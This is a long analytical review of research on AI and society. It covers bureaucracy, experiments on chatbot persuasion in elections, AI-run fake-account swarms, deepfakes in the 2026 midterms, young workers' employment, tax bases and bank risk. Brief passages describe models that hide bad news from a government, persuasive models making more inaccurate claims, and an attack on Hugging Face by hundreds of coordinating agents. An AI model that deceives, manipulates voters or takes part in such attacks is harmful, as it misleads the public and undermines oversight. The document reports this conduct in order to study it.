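An institution that does adapt may end up working quite differently. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi try to explain how by comparing AI with older ways of organising large numbers of people. They start from the fact that no one can know enough about a modern society to coordinate it. Markets and bureaucracies cope by using descriptions that leave out most of the detail, such as prices and census categories. Farrell and Shalizi call such a description a "coarse-graining". A language model is another coarse-graining, which condenses an enormous body of writing into something that people can question in ordinary language.

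The details a description leaves out can make some people richer and others poorer. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into grades so that buyers didn't have to examine it. If the top grade allowed 3 percent dirt, the owner of a grain elevator could buy one load with 1 percent dirt and a cheaper load with 5 percent, mix them in equal parts, and sell it all as top grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining what was wrong with a system that looked purely technical. Illinois put grain inspection under state control in 1871.

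Farrell and Shalizi expect similar conflicts over AI, with the added difficulty that nobody may be able to say plainly what a model has left out. If a benefits office used a model to rank applications, a group of claimants might notice that they always ranked near the bottom but be unable to name the rule that put them there.

They think it implausible that AI could replace a bureaucracy entirely, because officials have to reconcile goals that have no common measure as well as carry out a leader's orders. An agency deciding whether to approve a drug early has to weigh the patients who might die waiting against those the drug might harm, and a model has no objective way to settle that. People who predict full replacement tend to think only of carrying out orders, and so see disobedient or incompetent staff as the main problem. Officials could also get the answer they wanted from a model by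 rewording the question. A model trained to respect a government's ideology might hide bad news from it, as provincial officials in Maoist China did when they exaggerated harvests. The central government took the grain, and more than 30 million people starved.

In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell argues that reformers who want efficient government disagree about whom officials should answer to. DOGE's supporters wanted officials to respond mainly to the president. Other reformers want to give officials more freedom to respond to the public. An AI system built to make officials respond to the president might be useless for giving them that freedom.

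Governments may still try to do without officials. Hegemon's *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years. The article argues that such systems would still need engineers and data scientists, so a ruler would replace one group of subordinates with another. It also describes a Chinese system that flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Bureaucracies can evidently slow AI for bad reasons as well as good ones. A ruler who cares more about obedience than good decisions might accept all the faults that Farrell and Shalizi describe.

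### Better agencies or busier ones

Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, also expects bureaucracy to survive, and he is more hopeful about the result. He describes bureaucracy as the way society perceives, reasons, decides and remembers on a large scale, and he thinks AI could improve all of these. AI could also make agencies easier to scrutinise by helping outsiders follow how an official reached a decision.

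The economist James Broughel argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that agencies perform badly more because of their incentives than because they lack ability. His example is American rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and has to take account of the significant ones. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 programme offices, almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive change in their final rules.

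Writing a good comment on a proposed rule used to take a lot of work, so a detailed one suggested that its sender had something at stake and knew the subject. A chatbot can now supply the detail for anyone. Broughel compares the result to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad, so they offer a low price for every car and owners of good ones stop selling. If officials discount all comments, an engineer who knows why a rule won't work has less reason to spend a week explaining it. Fake comments were a problem before chatbots. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal internet regulations were fabricated.

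Broughel also doubts that AI would make agencies more open, because an agency's published reasons may not be its real ones. An agency that had already made up its mind could use AI to write a longer and more persuasive justification. Caputo accepts that this could happen and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he replies that Congress, the courts and the public could also use AI to check an agency's reasoning, which might motivate officials to do better.

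Caputo's answer works best where an outsider can compare a decision with something measurable. If an agency claims that a rule will save 200 lives a year, a congressional office could have AI redo the calculation from the published data. The office couldn't use AI to uncover a private conversation that nobody recorded. Broughel's objection is stronger for regulations than for routine services. Luukas Ilves, Estonia's former government chief information officer, hopes that AI agents will let people get a building permit in minutes. Applicants would notice that improvement whatever the officials' motives, provided the building was safe.

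### Which predictions have held

The Census and McKinsey figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change inside firms, though they made it less than two years ago. Some of their critics think such figures will soon stop mattering. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) reduces the dispute to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, in which case no jobs would be left. But an AI that could do all of a surgeon's work would still need a hospital willing to use it and an insurer willing to cover it. These requirements could delay the change for years without preventing it.

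Competition could shorten the delay. A law firm that waits for proof that a product is safe may lose clients to one that doesn't, and a government may hurry because a rival has announced a deadline. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that competition can also cancel out AI's savings. In legal services, for example, both sides may use it to produce more arguments, leaving clients no better off. That supports their doubts about quick economic benefits, but it would also give judges more to read.

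Their statement that researchers were nowhere near self-improving AI looks weaker than it did in 2025, because METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) offers evidence for their statement. Agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished research papers and did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor have an interest in the outcome, since they list the study among their own team's research in *At a glance*.

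They also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests, so this result may not contradict the prediction as worded. But the prediction gave readers little reason to expect that AI would beat professionals by so much.

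When the *AI 2027* researchers asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look pretty much as it did in 2025.

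## Whether AI is changing elections and public opinion

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about AI persuasion matter most for elections, where one voter in a hundred can decide who governs. People who worry about AI and elections make several claims that need different evidence. One is that a chatbot can change a voter's mind. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to talk with one and comparing their opinions with those of people who didn't. Another is that fake accounts, images and recordings can mislead a whole electorate. To test that, researchers would have to know who saw the material and how it affected their votes. A third is that voters who know about fakes will stop believing genuine evidence. To test that, researchers would have to study how people respond to genuine evidence.

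### What a short conversation does to an opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion. In these, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. After nine minutes on average, they agreed with the position about 9 points more, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

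Facts and evidence persuaded people more than storytelling or appeals to their moral values. Tailoring arguments to information about the person added less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues' accepted manuscript reports that a written message from GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 3.6 points more. They also found that extra training could make a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government could therefore get a persuasive chatbot even if the large AI companies refused to supply one.

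Opinions about presidential candidates moved less. Hause Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 election and had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100. The effect was larger among people who had opposed that candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) says that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In a similar test on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points, perhaps because fewer people had a settled view on psychedelics than on Trump.

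AI has also been more persuasive than human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI shifted opinions by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In a test of charitable giving, people gave Save the Children an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus after talking with AI, compared with an extra 7 pence after talking with a canvasser.

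The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can supply. That advantage may be smaller in door-to-door canvassing or a televised debate, where nobody can speak 300 words almost instantly, but the researchers tested only text.

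Some of the effect lasts. About a third of it remained after a month in Lin and colleagues' study, and 36 to 42 percent in the 2025 British experiments. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A campaign would therefore do best to hold these conversations close to the vote or repeat them, though nobody has tested whether repetition adds to the effect.

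### More claims, more of them false

Across the 2025 experiments, fact-checking software rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate. Accuracy fell as the models became more persuasive. In the most persuasive set-ups, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16 percent across all set-ups. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation with the most persuasive models and about one with a typical model.

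The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The 2026 study gives more reason for concern, because participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied. If listeners can't tell when a chatbot is wrong, a campaign loses little by using an inaccurate one.

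Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stick to facts, but the chatbots made more inaccurate claims for right-wing candidates than for left-wing ones in all three countries studied (the United States, Canada and Poland). Fact-checking would not catch every misleading argument. One of the researchers told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

Some voters may be more guarded with a chatbot they think is politically biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people saw it as biased. Suspicion doesn't protect people completely, though. The AI in Lin and colleagues' study shifted participants' views even though they knew it would try to persuade them.

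### From an experiment to votes

A shift of three points on a scale of 0 to 100 doesn't mean that three voters in 100 change sides. A Trump supporter whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 16 will still vote for Trump. Participants were also paid, and they spent several minutes on a single argument that nobody rebutted. During a campaign, voters can ignore the chatbot, and they also hear from the other side. Vargiu and Nai estimate that ordinary political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point.

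A rough estimate of the votes a campaign could gain multiplies the number of voters by four shares:

votes gained = voters × share reached × share open to change × share of those persuaded × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose 5 percent of a million voters have a full conversation with a candidate's chatbot. Of these, 20 percent might still change their vote, the chatbot persuades 10 percent of that group, and a third of the effect lasts until election day. The candidate gains 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 × ⅓, or about 333 votes, which is 0.03 percent of the total.

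All of these shares are assumptions. The 10 percent has to apply only to people who could still change their vote, because an experiment's average already includes people who had made up their minds. The estimate can be checked by taking the upper end of Lin and colleagues' average, three points, leaving out the 20 percent, and generously treating each point as one vote per 100 people. This gives 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.03 × ⅓, or 500 votes.

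A few hundred votes per million occasionally decide an election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. At 333 votes per million, a chatbot would have gained a candidate about 2,000 votes there. If both candidates had equally good chatbots that reached the same number of people, most of the effect would cancel out.

The number of people reached matters most, because it has the most room to grow. The 2025 experiments suggest that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Reaching half the voters instead of 5 percent would multiply the gain by ten. A campaign would struggle to get half of all voters to talk with its chatbot, but many voters already ask other chatbots about politics. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state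 news agency Xinhua, reports a survey in which one in five US voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. Twice as many had already received election information in an AI search summary.

These chatbots don't usually campaign for anyone, so the experiments don't measure how much the chatbots influence people. But groups on the left and the right have begun tracking what AI systems tell voters about candidates and advising campaigns on how to change it. The companies that build the systems have more direct control. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a company could tilt a contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to the models.

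### Accounts that imitate a public

An operation that runs thousands of fake accounts can reach people without their agreeing to a conversation. Russia's Internet Research Agency tried this on Twitter in 2016 with human staff. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could overcome some of the limits of relying on human staff, who are expensive and can write and adjust only so many posts.

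A malicious AI swarm is a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and remember past exchanges. The accounts work towards a shared goal but write differently from one another. They change tactics according to how people respond, need little human supervision, and can operate across several platforms.

Suppose a town's residents are discussing in an online group whether to close the local hospital. Fifteen accounts comment, and twelve favour closure, so one reader concludes that most of her neighbours want it closed. If one operator runs ten of those twelve accounts, the reader has heard from only two neighbours in favour and three against. The comments can mislead her without containing a false fact or a good argument, because she is relying on the number of people who seem to agree. Schroeder and colleagues think that people are influenced more by what their peers appear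 to believe than by evidence.

The ten accounts would be more convincing if they had spent months posting about everyday topics such as football and potholes. They would also be harder to detect than older fake accounts, which were often exposed because they posted similar text at similar times. An operator could try several versions of an argument, see which ones got replies, and have every account repeat the best one in different words.

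Much of this is projection. Schroeder and colleagues point to deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that language models will learn from them. They describe the harm swarms could do to democracy as conditional, and they don't document a full swarm that changed an election.

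More recent operations use AI in a simpler way. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fake news stories under the names of seven invented journalists (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The operatives targeted small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published the stories. People still ran the operation and used ChatGPT for the writing. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents divided up work among themselves without a human plan, but they didn't have to win anyone's trust over months.

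A swarm would still need an audience, and new accounts start without followers. Platforms can also demand proof of identity or limit how often an account posts. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordination between accounts rather than judge whether posts are true. This would avoid arguments about who decides what counts as misinformation, but it could also flag genuine protest movements, which produce sudden bursts of similar posts. Platforms may not look very hard, because fake accounts can add to the activity they sell to advertisers.

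### Fewer deepfakes than expected in 2024

Countries with more than half the world's population held major elections in 2024, shortly after AI became able to produce convincing fakes. *Generative Propaganda (2025)* reports that campaigns and their supporters made less use of AI to pass off invented events as real than researchers had expected. It mentions several exceptions in which fraudulent deepfakes seemed to have an effect, and cites a detailed review of the year's incidents by Trauthig and colleagues. Much of the AI material was not meant to fool anyone. Some promoted a candidate or mocked an opponent with obviously artificial images, and some was produced in bulk to drown out other views.

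In one of the best-known deceptions, New Hampshire voters received calls in January 2024 in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission ruled within weeks that an existing law on automated calls covered AI-cloned voices, and it later fined the consultant who commissioned the calls $6 million, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)*. Biden won the primary anyway. In Louisiana, a candidate for mayor partly blamed his defeat on a deepfake advertisement. He may be right, but losing candidates have an incentive to blame something other than their own campaigns.

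Candidates' ordinary use of AI grew over the same period. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran AI detectors on websites, emails and X posts from a sample of 12,977 US candidates between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content increased significantly, and the campaigns using it often didn't disclose it. Challengers used more of it than incumbents, perhaps because they have fewer staff to write for them.

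By 2025, 26 states had passed laws that ban deceptive AI content in elections or require campaigns to label it. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that, overall, candidates in states with such laws didn't use measurably less AI than candidates elsewhere. The laws may still have worked, because most cover only "materially deceptive" material, and a campaign can legally have a chatbot draft its website. The study measured how much AI content campaigns produced, not whether it won them votes.

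### $137 million of AI advertising in 2026

AI was much easier to find in the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 advertisements made at least partly with AI and worth more than $137 million, according to Xinhua. The value for the 2024 elections was $50,000. Only about a quarter of the 2026 advertisements disclosed the use of AI, according to Jewish Exponent's *When Seeing Isn't Believing*.

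Some of the advertisements showed things that never happened. One, against Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, showed him laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Another, in Wisconsin, showed the congressional candidate Rebecca Cooke making contemptuous remarks about voters that she never made.

The $137 million measures spending and is little guide to how many voters the advertisements fooled or persuaded. It includes advertisements that used AI for only part of their content. Campaigns made misleading attack advertisements before AI, and without it they would have spent much of this money on other advertisements. AI's own effect is therefore the difference in influence between an AI advertisement and the one it replaced. If a whole advertising campaign usually moves less than one percent of votes, that difference is probably smaller still, except where a fabricated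 scene persuades people of something that an ordinary advertisement could not.

Foreign operations also used AI. Swenson (2026) reported in *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* that videos, probably Russian, targeted two Democratic Senate candidates shortly before the vote, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and James Talarico in Texas. X removed the original posts, but copies remained online, some with hundreds of shares. Even if each share reached a hundred people, a copy shared 500 times would reach only 50,000, in states where millions vote. But the video about Brown clearly harmed Haya Akbik, one of his former interns, by using her name and photograph for claims she had never made.

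*Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported ten days before the vote that the electoral impact of these ads was "yet to be seen". The figures on ads, spending and shares describe what campaigns produced. Finding out whether the ads changed any result requires comparing voters who saw them with similar voters who didn't.

### Whether voters stop believing real recordings

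A politician caught on tape can now say AI made the recording. Researchers call the advantage this gives to dishonest people the liar's dividend. The excuse can work even if voters never see a convincing deepfake, as long as they know such fakes exist. Schroeder and colleagues add that some propagandists may be happy for people to discover their fakes, because exposure can spread as much confusion as a successful deception.

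Checking whether material is genuine has also become harder. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed, who worked on the study, writes that the chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories. But most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a recording is genuine may get a confident wrong answer.

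There is less direct evidence that AI makes people more doubtful in general than that it persuades them. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to reduce trust in elections and the media than to change how people see a particular candidate. This is hard to confirm with polls because trust was already falling. Believing less also isn't always bad, since some of what people see is false.

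A better test would show people both real and fake recordings. Suppose voters believe 80 percent of the real ones and 40 percent of the fakes. After months of news about deepfakes, they believe 60 percent of the real ones and 20 percent of the fakes. If half the recordings are real, voters judge 70 percent correctly both before and after. They are harder to fool, but a journalist with a genuine recording of a bribe now convinces 60 people in 100, down from 80. If belief in the fakes had dropped to 20 percent while belief in the real recordings stayed at 80, the news would have improved voters' judgment, and they would have judged 80 percent of the recordings correctly.

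### What researchers would have to measure

A field experiment during a campaign could show whether AI conversations win votes. In the simplest design, researchers would offer a chatbot to a random half of voters and compare how the two halves voted. With the assumptions used above, the difference would be only 0.03 percentage points, because 95 percent of those offered the chatbot would never have the conversation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 35 million people in each half.

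The researchers would need far fewer people if they waited until people had agreed to talk, then had the chatbot discuss the candidate with half of them and something unrelated with the others. The expected difference would then be 0.20 × 0.10 × ⅓, or about 0.67 percentage points, which requires roughly 88,000 people in each group. If one voter in 20 accepted, the campaign would have to make about 3.5 million offers, which a national party could do. Ballots are secret, so the researchers would have to ask people how they had voted, though public records in the United States show who turned out.

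To measure the effect of fake accounts, researchers would need data that only the platforms have, including which accounts share an operator and who saw their posts. When a platform found a network of fake accounts during a campaign, it could hide the posts from a random half of users immediately and from everyone else a week later. At the end of that week, researchers could ask users in both halves which candidate they preferred and what they thought their neighbours believed.

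## Whether labour markets, tax systems and financial regulators can absorb AI

Governments have much better data on jobs than on fake accounts. Every month, the US government surveys about 60,000 households on who is working and about 119,000 businesses and public agencies on how many people they employ. These surveys show no mass unemployment so far, and the unemployment rate was 4 percent in November 2026. Economists disagree about whether AI will later take over work faster than people can find other jobs. If it does, unemployment offices, training colleges and tax authorities will be under strain at the same time.

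### Twenty million jobs in four years or in twenty

In October 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) counted a US workforce of about 170 million people, of whom 7 million were unemployed. Suppose AI eliminates 20 million jobs in total, and employers can hire at most 3 million displaced people a year.

If AI eliminates 20 million jobs over 20 years, a million people (0.6 percent of the workforce) lose their jobs each year, and all of them can find new ones. If the same losses take four years, 5 million people (about 3 percent) lose their jobs each year, and 2 million of them can't find new ones. After four years, 8 million more people are out of work, and unemployment has risen from 4 percent to about 9 percent. Even if AI then eliminates no more jobs, finding work for those people takes almost three more years.

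A fixed limit on hiring is a strong assumption, because employers may hire more when more people are looking. Suppose instead that half of the displaced people who are out of work at the start of a year find a job during it. With 5 million newly displaced each year, the number out of work is 5 million after one year, 7.5 million after two and 8.75 million after three. It levels off at 10 million, when 5 million people find work each year and 5 million others lose it. The general formula is:

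number out of work in the long run = people displaced per year ÷ share who find work each year

If only a quarter found work each year, the number would level off at 20 million. Unemployment keeps rising only if displacement speeds up, or if work becomes harder to find as more people compete for the same vacancies.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation, which is a reason to expect a difficult transition even if AI eventually creates as many jobs as it destroys. The paper uses US census data to compare existing firms with new ones since 1978. An existing firm can cut staff within weeks, but some of the replacement jobs will be at firms that nobody has founded yet.

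Unemployment insurance works best when people are out of work for a short time. Most US states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. In October, 2 million people, about 28 percent of the unemployed, had been looking for work for longer than that. Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026) reports that the job site Indeed calls November's similar figure the highest outside a recession since 1950. The system also struggles when many people apply at once. In spring 2020, new claims jumped from about 200,000 a week to more than 6 million. State websites crashed, and the Government Accountability Office later estimated that $100 billion to $135 billion in pandemic unemployment payments went to fraud. Training colleges can't expand quickly either. A nursing course with 200 places needs more teachers and hospital placements before it can take 2,000 students.

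Unemployment insurance also does little for someone who never gets hired, because eligibility depends on past earnings. Almost 800,000 of the people unemployed in October were looking for their first job. This gap matters because the clearest signs of an AI effect so far are in hiring.

### The 19 percent gap among young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

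Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by about 19 percent relative to the others. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

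The 19 percent gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations and because less exposed work grew. It does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Since 2022, young people in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs.

Among young workers, employment fell in occupations where people mostly have Anthropic's Claude do tasks for them, but didn't fall in the same way where they mostly use Claude for help with their own work. This is one piece of evidence that AI contributed to the fall, because rising interest rates wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

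However, occupations more exposed to AI also employ more graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for this, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 percentage points to 9. The smaller figure is better if something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The larger one may be better if AI replaces knowledge that people learn at university, because controlling for education then removes part of AI's own effect.

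The exposed occupations had also been through a boom and a decline before ChatGPT. Compared with the least exposed group, young people's employment in the most exposed group rose by about 13 points early in the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30, so the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the boom. A national survey found a gap of just 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results describe a pattern and don't measure what AI caused.

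### Whether remote work is the real cause

Software developers and management consultants can use AI for much of their work, and they can also do it from home. A manager may find it harder to train a beginner she rarely meets, so she has a reason to hire someone experienced. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work explains much of what other researchers have blamed on AI.

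Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Occupations more exposed to AI also tend to be better suited to remote work, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean identical rankings). Examined separately, each measure predicts that the junior share of new hires will be about 5 percentage points lower by 2025 in occupations that score high on it. When both are in the same model, suitability for remote work still predicts the decline, but the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

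When Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the same adjustment for remote work in the ADP records, their 18-point gap shrank only to about 15 points. They also found slower growth for young workers in AI-exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which remote work can't fully explain.

The two studies measure slightly different things. If a firm halved its hiring of both juniors and seniors, its young workforce would shrink in the payroll data, but the junior share of its hires wouldn't change. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out a large effect of AI on labour markets, and their data stop in 2025.

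Timing doesn't show whether AI or remote work caused the decline in junior hiring. David Deming, a Harvard economist, thinks remote work is the more likely cause because the decline began about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But remote work spread mainly in 2020 and 2021, and the gap in the ADP records was still widening in 2026. Either could have taken time to affect hiring, and both could have contributed. To separate their effects, researchers need to know which firms adopted AI and which let staff work from home. Even then, firms that adopt AI may differ from those that don't in other ways that affect hiring.

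### Graduates, managers and the monthly payroll figures

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Robert Fairlie and Wu found no statistically significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US college graduates. This is evidence against a general crisis for graduates, but it is compatible with a hiring gap in occupations exposed to AI. Graduates who can't get programming jobs don't count as unemployed if they become hotel managers, or if they go back to university and stop looking for work. The lack of a statistically significant rise also doesn't prove that there was no rise.

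International evidence is similarly mixed. Rost and Stephany cite a study of 110 economies in which job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. Researchers blame Germany's recession for most of the decline in young people's employment there.

In their own study, Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. They randomly assigned the managers to read about either standardised tasks or tasks requiring judgement and knowledge of the context. On a five-point scale, the second group was 0.54 points less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. Because assignment was random, this difference can be attributed to the type of task. The experiment measured only what managers said they would do, so it doesn't show whom they will actually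 hire. In a separate question, managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners.

The latest US payroll figures are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). But the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't treat a monthly change as statistically significant unless it is about 122,000 or more. It has also revised September's gain from 29,000 to 60,000 and then down to 3,000, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026).

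Unemployment still fell slightly in November, partly because the workforce shrank by 178,000. Some economists think the United States may need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady, because more people are retiring and fewer immigrants are arriving. AI is also creating jobs in building and manufacturing through data-centre construction, where spending reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier. New jobs for electricians could offset a drop in programmer hiring in the monthly total, but they wouldn't help the programmers who weren't hired.

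### How much of a government's income comes from wages

The US government collected about $5.2 trillion in fiscal year 2025. According to the Treasury, about 51 percent came from individual income tax, 33 percent from payroll taxes and 9 percent from corporate income tax. Wages make up roughly two thirds of the income that households report. If they also account for two thirds of individual income tax, taxes on wages provide about two thirds of all federal revenue.

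Suppose a company replaces staff with AI, and $100 that it used to pay in wages becomes profit. The company and its employees paid $15.30 in payroll taxes on the wages, and the employees might have paid another $12 in income tax, for a total of $27.30. Corporate tax on the profit is 21 percent, or $21. If the company spends the profit on servers, it can usually deduct the full cost straight away and may owe no tax on that profit that year. Shareholders may pay tax later on dividends or when they sell shares, but many pension funds and foreign investors owe little or nothing.

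Total tax revenue could still grow. If wages fell from 60 to 45 percent of national income while the economy grew by a third, total wages would be unchanged and profits would be much larger. The government's difficulty would be timing, since workers might lose their jobs before the extra growth came. Payroll taxes also pay for specific programmes, including Social Security pensions and unemployment insurance, and higher corporate profits wouldn't help fund these unless Congress changed the law.

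In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that if machines can do virtually all economically valuable work, the tax base may erode "precisely when the need for redistribution is greatest". The state would then have to find another way to pay for people's pensions, whether or not people also lost political leverage once it no longer needed their work.

### What economists would tax instead

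Korinek and Lockwood divide the change into two stages. In the first, AI displaces human labour but people still do most of the consuming. They find that consumption taxes could then become a main source of revenue. A tax authority can collect them where the buyer lives, even if the AI company reports its profits in another country. Governments might also have more reason to tax some goods at higher rates than others. Economists usually worry about how taxes affect people's willingness to work, but this matters less when few people have jobs.

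*The future of tax policy*, a shorter article by Korinek and Lockwood (2026), distinguishes AI services that people consume, such as a family's subscription to an AI tutor, from AI that firms use to produce something else, such as a factory's scheduling system. Taxing the scheduling system would raise the cost of the factory's products and discourage investment. A flat tax on every token would fall on both kinds of AI, which is an argument against the token tax discussed earlier. The distinction can be hard to enforce, since someone can use the same chatbot to plan a holiday and run a business.

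In the second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the economic value and use a growing share of resources themselves. Taxing what people buy might then raise too little. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting. Suppose AI systems control assets worth $100 billion that grow by 10 percent a year. A government that takes $10 billion a year can do so indefinitely, while one that takes $5 billion lets the assets grow and can take more later. The best rate depends on how much people value money now compared with money later.

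They also assess taxes on robots and computing power, as well as sovereign wealth funds and windfall clauses. A sovereign wealth fund would give the state shares in AI companies, and therefore part of their profits. Under a windfall clause, a company commits in advance to share profits above some very high level.

Consumption taxes take a larger share of income from poor people, who spend most of what they receive. A government could offset this by returning some of the revenue as an equal payment to everyone. If a 20 percent tax cost a poor household $4,000 a year and a rich one $20,000, a payment of $8,000 to each would leave the poor household $4,000 better off. The United States would have to build much of this system from scratch, because it is the only OECD member without a national value-added tax, the usual broad tax on consumption. If it waited until payroll tax revenue had begun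 to shrink, it would face several years of borrowing or spending cuts.

### Ten banks that make the same mistake

Banks can fail much faster than a tax base can shrink. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025) warns that many firms could misjudge the same risk if they relied on similar models.

Suppose ten banks each have a 5 percent chance in a given year of badly underestimating the risk of property loans. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten do so in the same year is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. If they all use the same faulty model, the chance is 5 percent. In both cases, an average of half a bank per year gets into trouble. But when one bank fails, the other nine can buy its loans and take over its customers, whereas when all ten are in trouble, none can do this without help from the state.

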